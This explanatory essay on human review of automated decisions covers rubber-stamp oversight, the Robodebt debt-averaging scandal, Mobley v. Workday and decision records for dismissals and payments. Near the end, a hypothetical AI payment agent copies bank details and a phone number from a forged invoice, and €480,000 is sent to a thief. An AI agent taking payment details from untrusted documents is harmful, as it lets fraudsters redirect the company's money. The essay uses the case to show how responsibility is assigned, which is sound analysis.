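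A reviewer of dismissals is in a similar position, because even a good one will miss some errors. If the software makes 1,000 recommendations a year, a reviewer who meets the earlier target of catching 80% of the errors will still sign ten wrongful dismissals. The employer can easily blame the reviewer for any one of them, but should still expect about ten more the next year.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, is more concerned with organisations that use the signature to escape the law. Wagner uses *quasi-automation* to mean adding people to an otherwise automated process merely to rubber-stamp its output. In testimony to Canadian legislators (openparliament.ca), the speaker used the same term for decisions that somebody looks at for three to five seconds.

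The incentive remains. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role. A company could therefore have gained by saying its system had a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did. But European courts have closed some of this gap since Wagner wrote. Uber had two reviewers and written instructions, and the Amsterdam court still treated three of its deactivations as solely automated.

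### Proving that oversight works

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these policies do harm even when everyone means well. People are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, as many of the experiments described earlier also found. But once a policy requires human oversight, officials feel safe adopting an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. The agency's leaders and the vendor can then take credit when the algorithm works and blame the operator when it fails.

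Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed them for "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could certainly have investigated better, but they did not choose to buy the system.

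Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, first by showing that the decision suits one. The case for leaving a decision to people alone is stronger the more it depends on individual discretion and the less reliable the algorithm is. If the agency plans to have people use the algorithm in making decisions, it would need evidence that they can oversee this particular algorithm and that using it improves their decisions. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public first, then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The agency would publish its report for public review and keep monitoring after launch.

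A private employer could adopt most of this by testing its reviewers on seeded cases before the software affects anyone. The test would cost little compared with one wrongful dismissal. The proposal's drawback is that it makes the existing process the default without testing it. If managers working alone wrongly dismiss 8% of the people they select, and software with mediocre review would wrongly dismiss 4%, delaying the software for a year to wait for proof also harms workers. The employer should therefore test its managers' unaided decisions on the same cases.

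Crootof and colleagues agree that lawmakers often add a person carelessly, but they object to judging the person by accuracy alone. They list nine roles. A person can correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, explain the decision, show respect for the individual, carry responsibility, or slow the process down. A person can also be there to symbolize that something has been done, to preserve a job, or to help people use the system. A manager who catches few errors might still treat a worker decently by hearing her out. They argue that the law should state which role the person is meant to fill, and then regulate the whole system so that the person can fill it.

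That answers part of Green's criticism. If reviewers fail because they lack records or time, the employer can supply both and test whether this helped. Better design can't stop a company from using a bad review as legal cover, which takes a court or regulator willing to examine how a signed decision was reviewed. It also can't make a system with an unacceptable purpose acceptable. Suppose a warehouse sets a target that workers can meet only by skipping their breaks. A perfect reviewer would correctly confirm every missed target, and, as Green warns, the quality of the review would make the practice harder to criticise.

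### Robodebt

Green does not conclude that agencies should simply remove human oversight. Australia removed human checks in its Robodebt scheme, with disastrous results, although the software did only simple arithmetic and used no AI.

The country's welfare agency had long compared the income that people on benefits reported with tax office records. Before the scheme, staff selected about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They investigated each one, often obtaining payslips from the employer, before demanding any money back. From 2016, an online system generated as many as 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing.

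Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. If the person did not supply payslips, sometimes from years before, the system spread the total evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each fortnight she claimed, so the system charges her A$5,850 that she does not owe. Staff who saw her payslips would have noticed at once that they stopped halfway through the year.

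When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that money from about 381,000 of them.

A Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 directed its strongest criticism at ministers and senior officials. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averaging would need new legislation, but the cabinet papers said it would not. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, failed to ask about this and so allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible, did nothing of substance when she learned of information exposing the illegality.

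The scheme also shows that reasons, compensation and correction can each occur without the others. Some people appealed, and members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings in the individual cases but kept using the method on everybody else until November 2019. Staff who objected could not stop it either.

The 2021 settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million after the commission uncovered more evidence of what officials knew. Taxpayers bear that cost. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times, but it could not impose penalties on those who had left.

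Keeping the staff would probably have prevented most of the false debts, as long as the staff still had to obtain payslips. If they had only had to approve the averaged figures, the debts would have been just as unlawful, and the staff could have been blamed for them.

### Dividing the responsibility

Crootof and colleagues say it may be legitimate to hold a reviewer responsible if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. If one of these was missing, responsibility should move to whoever could have supplied it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that failures in such arrangements are often outside the reviewer's control, and recommends assigning responsibility in ways that avoid scapegoating.

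| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The care taken over one case | Ignoring evidence they had the time and power to use, or making false entries |
| Process owner | The records on the screen, the order of the steps, and what happens when time runs out | A review that cannot catch a known kind of error |
| Senior management | Staffing, targets, and whether to use the system | Too few reviewers, or a system left running after it failed its tests |
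| Vendor | The model, its updates and its documentation | Defects it should have found, and changes it did not disclose |

The process owner is the manager in charge of how the review works. Companies often leave this role vacant. IT looks after the software and HR supplies the reviewers, but nobody is responsible for whether the software and reviewers together catch errors. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend naming someone responsible for the end-to-end safety of the deployed system.

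This division is for internal use and should not reduce what the organisation owes to outsiders. A dismissed worker should not have to wait for compensation while HR and IT argue about the scanner. But the division does affect what the organisation fixes. All three people who approved Citigroup's mistaken Revlon payment misunderstood the same loan software, so punishing the last of them would have left the confusing screen in place.

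Contracts often limit the vendor's liability. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law journal article, argues that these limits distance the makers of AI products from the harm they cause, and proposes moving liability from the person in the loop to the people outside it. Suppose a company pays €60,000 a year for payment software, under a contract that limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If a faulty update sends €480,000 to a thief, the company bears at least €420,000 of the loss, even if the vendor admits the fault. The company can try to negotiate a higher limit, but only before it signs.

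### Mobley v. Workday

A contract between a vendor and an employer does not bind the workers, who may try to sue the vendor directly. The leading US case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns hiring rather than dismissals. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform, and every employer rejected him. He says the rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers.

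US discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent* that Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday continue in July 2024 on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to the company. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. In her reading, Workday's software took part in the hiring decisions because it recommended some applicants and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote.

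The same statutes forbid discriminatory dismissals, so this reasoning could also apply to a vendor whose software recommends whom to dismiss. The vendor of the theft-risk score for cashiers in the earlier example would be a good candidate, because the retailer does not know how the software weighs each person. A program that compares total idle minutes with the employer's own limit looks much more like rote application. Either way, a worker would have to show discrimination, so a scanner fault that could have affected anyone would not be enough.

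Chang argues that Workday can be an employer's agent even though employers cannot see its rules. An agent normally acts under the employer's control, but Chang says the law requires only a right of control, which employers keep because they can switch features off, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. No appeal court has yet ruled on this argument in this case.

In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join together in an age discrimination claim against Workday. The standard at that stage is low, and courts take a "more exacting look" once the parties have exchanged evidence (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). In June 2026, she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

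More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026, the company asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminated.

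Workday's defence depends on what those recruiters did. If they examined the applications themselves, more of the responsibility lies with the employers. If they never opened the files of applicants the software ranked low, the software in effect made the decision.

Workday also argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak because most applications are unsuccessful at any employer, and the software could still have changed how often older people got through. A record of which applicants the software had scored, and who had looked at their applications afterwards, would settle much of this dispute.

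### The decision record

An organisation can create such a record for each case it reviews. This one is for the picker's mistaken dismissal.

| Entry | What to keep | The picker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The proposed action, the score, the rule applied and the software version | Dismiss, for 132 idle minutes against a limit of 120, version 4.2 |
| Evidence seen | Each record the reviewer opened, as it stood at the time | Scan log and timesheet |
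| First judgement | The reviewer's own finding and confidence, before seeing the recommendation | 132 idle minutes, fairly sure |
| Reasons | The reviewer's own words, referring to the evidence | "Four long gaps, with no breaks or meetings recorded" |
| Time spent | Active time on this case, and the day's workload | 3 minutes, on a day with 90 cases |
| Authority | The reviewer's name and role, and what they could do without permission | Site HR manager, who could reject the dismissal |

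The system should log the version, the evidence and the time automatically, because a reviewer who skipped the equipment log is unlikely to record having skipped it. It should lock the entries after the decision and store any correction separately. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend keeping the policy rule that authorised the action and any signs of uncertainty the system gave at the time.

If the software uses a language model that the vendor hosts, the organisation should save the exact input and output as well as the version number. The vendor may withdraw that version, and the same model can give different answers to the same question.

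A candid record can also help the other side in court, so some lawyers will advise writing less. Law360 reports that Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data because the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it. An employer could try to protect its reviewers' notes the same way by routing them through its lawyers. But it can hardly use secret records to show that a review took place, and SB 947 can put the burden of proving this on the employer.

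#### A wrongful dismissal claim

Suppose the picker sues and says her scanner was frozen. Her lawyer gets the record and sees that the reviewer never opened the equipment log, which would have confirmed her account. The employer would be wise to settle. If the record had shown that the reviewer checked the log, found the scanner working and telephoned her, the employer would have a much stronger defence.

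The employer can use the same entries to decide who should answer for the mistake. If the equipment log was not available on the review screen, the process owner should have added it. If it was one click away, the reviewer would look more at fault had the workload been manageable. But at 25 minutes each, the 90 cases would have taken 37.5 hours, and senior management should answer for a workload that no reviewer could have examined properly in a day.

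The employer can then search its records for other people it dismissed or warned over gaps in their scans when no one had opened the equipment log. It should reopen those cases without waiting for more claims.

#### An inquiry into a mistaken payment

Suppose an AI agent prepares the €480,000 payment, an approver releases it, and the real supplier calls a week later to ask for its money. The company has to contact its bank immediately, since the chance of recovering the money shrinks by the hour. It can get the account number, the time of release and the names of those involved from the record. It can investigate who was responsible after it has told the bank.

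The approver's entry reads "New bank details confirmed by phone". If the company's phone log shows no call, the approver made a false entry and should answer for it. The approver may instead have called the number on the screen, which the saved output shows the agent had copied from the forged invoice. In that case, the approver followed the procedure as the screen presented it, so most of the responsibility lies with the process owner, who let the agent fill in that field. The vendor may share it if it promised in the contract that the number would come from the supplier file.

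The company should take that field away from the agent and look for other payments the same version prepared. If the agent had handled 2,300 payments since its last update and 11 went to newly changed accounts, staff could call those 11 suppliers the same day, using the phone numbers in last year's files.
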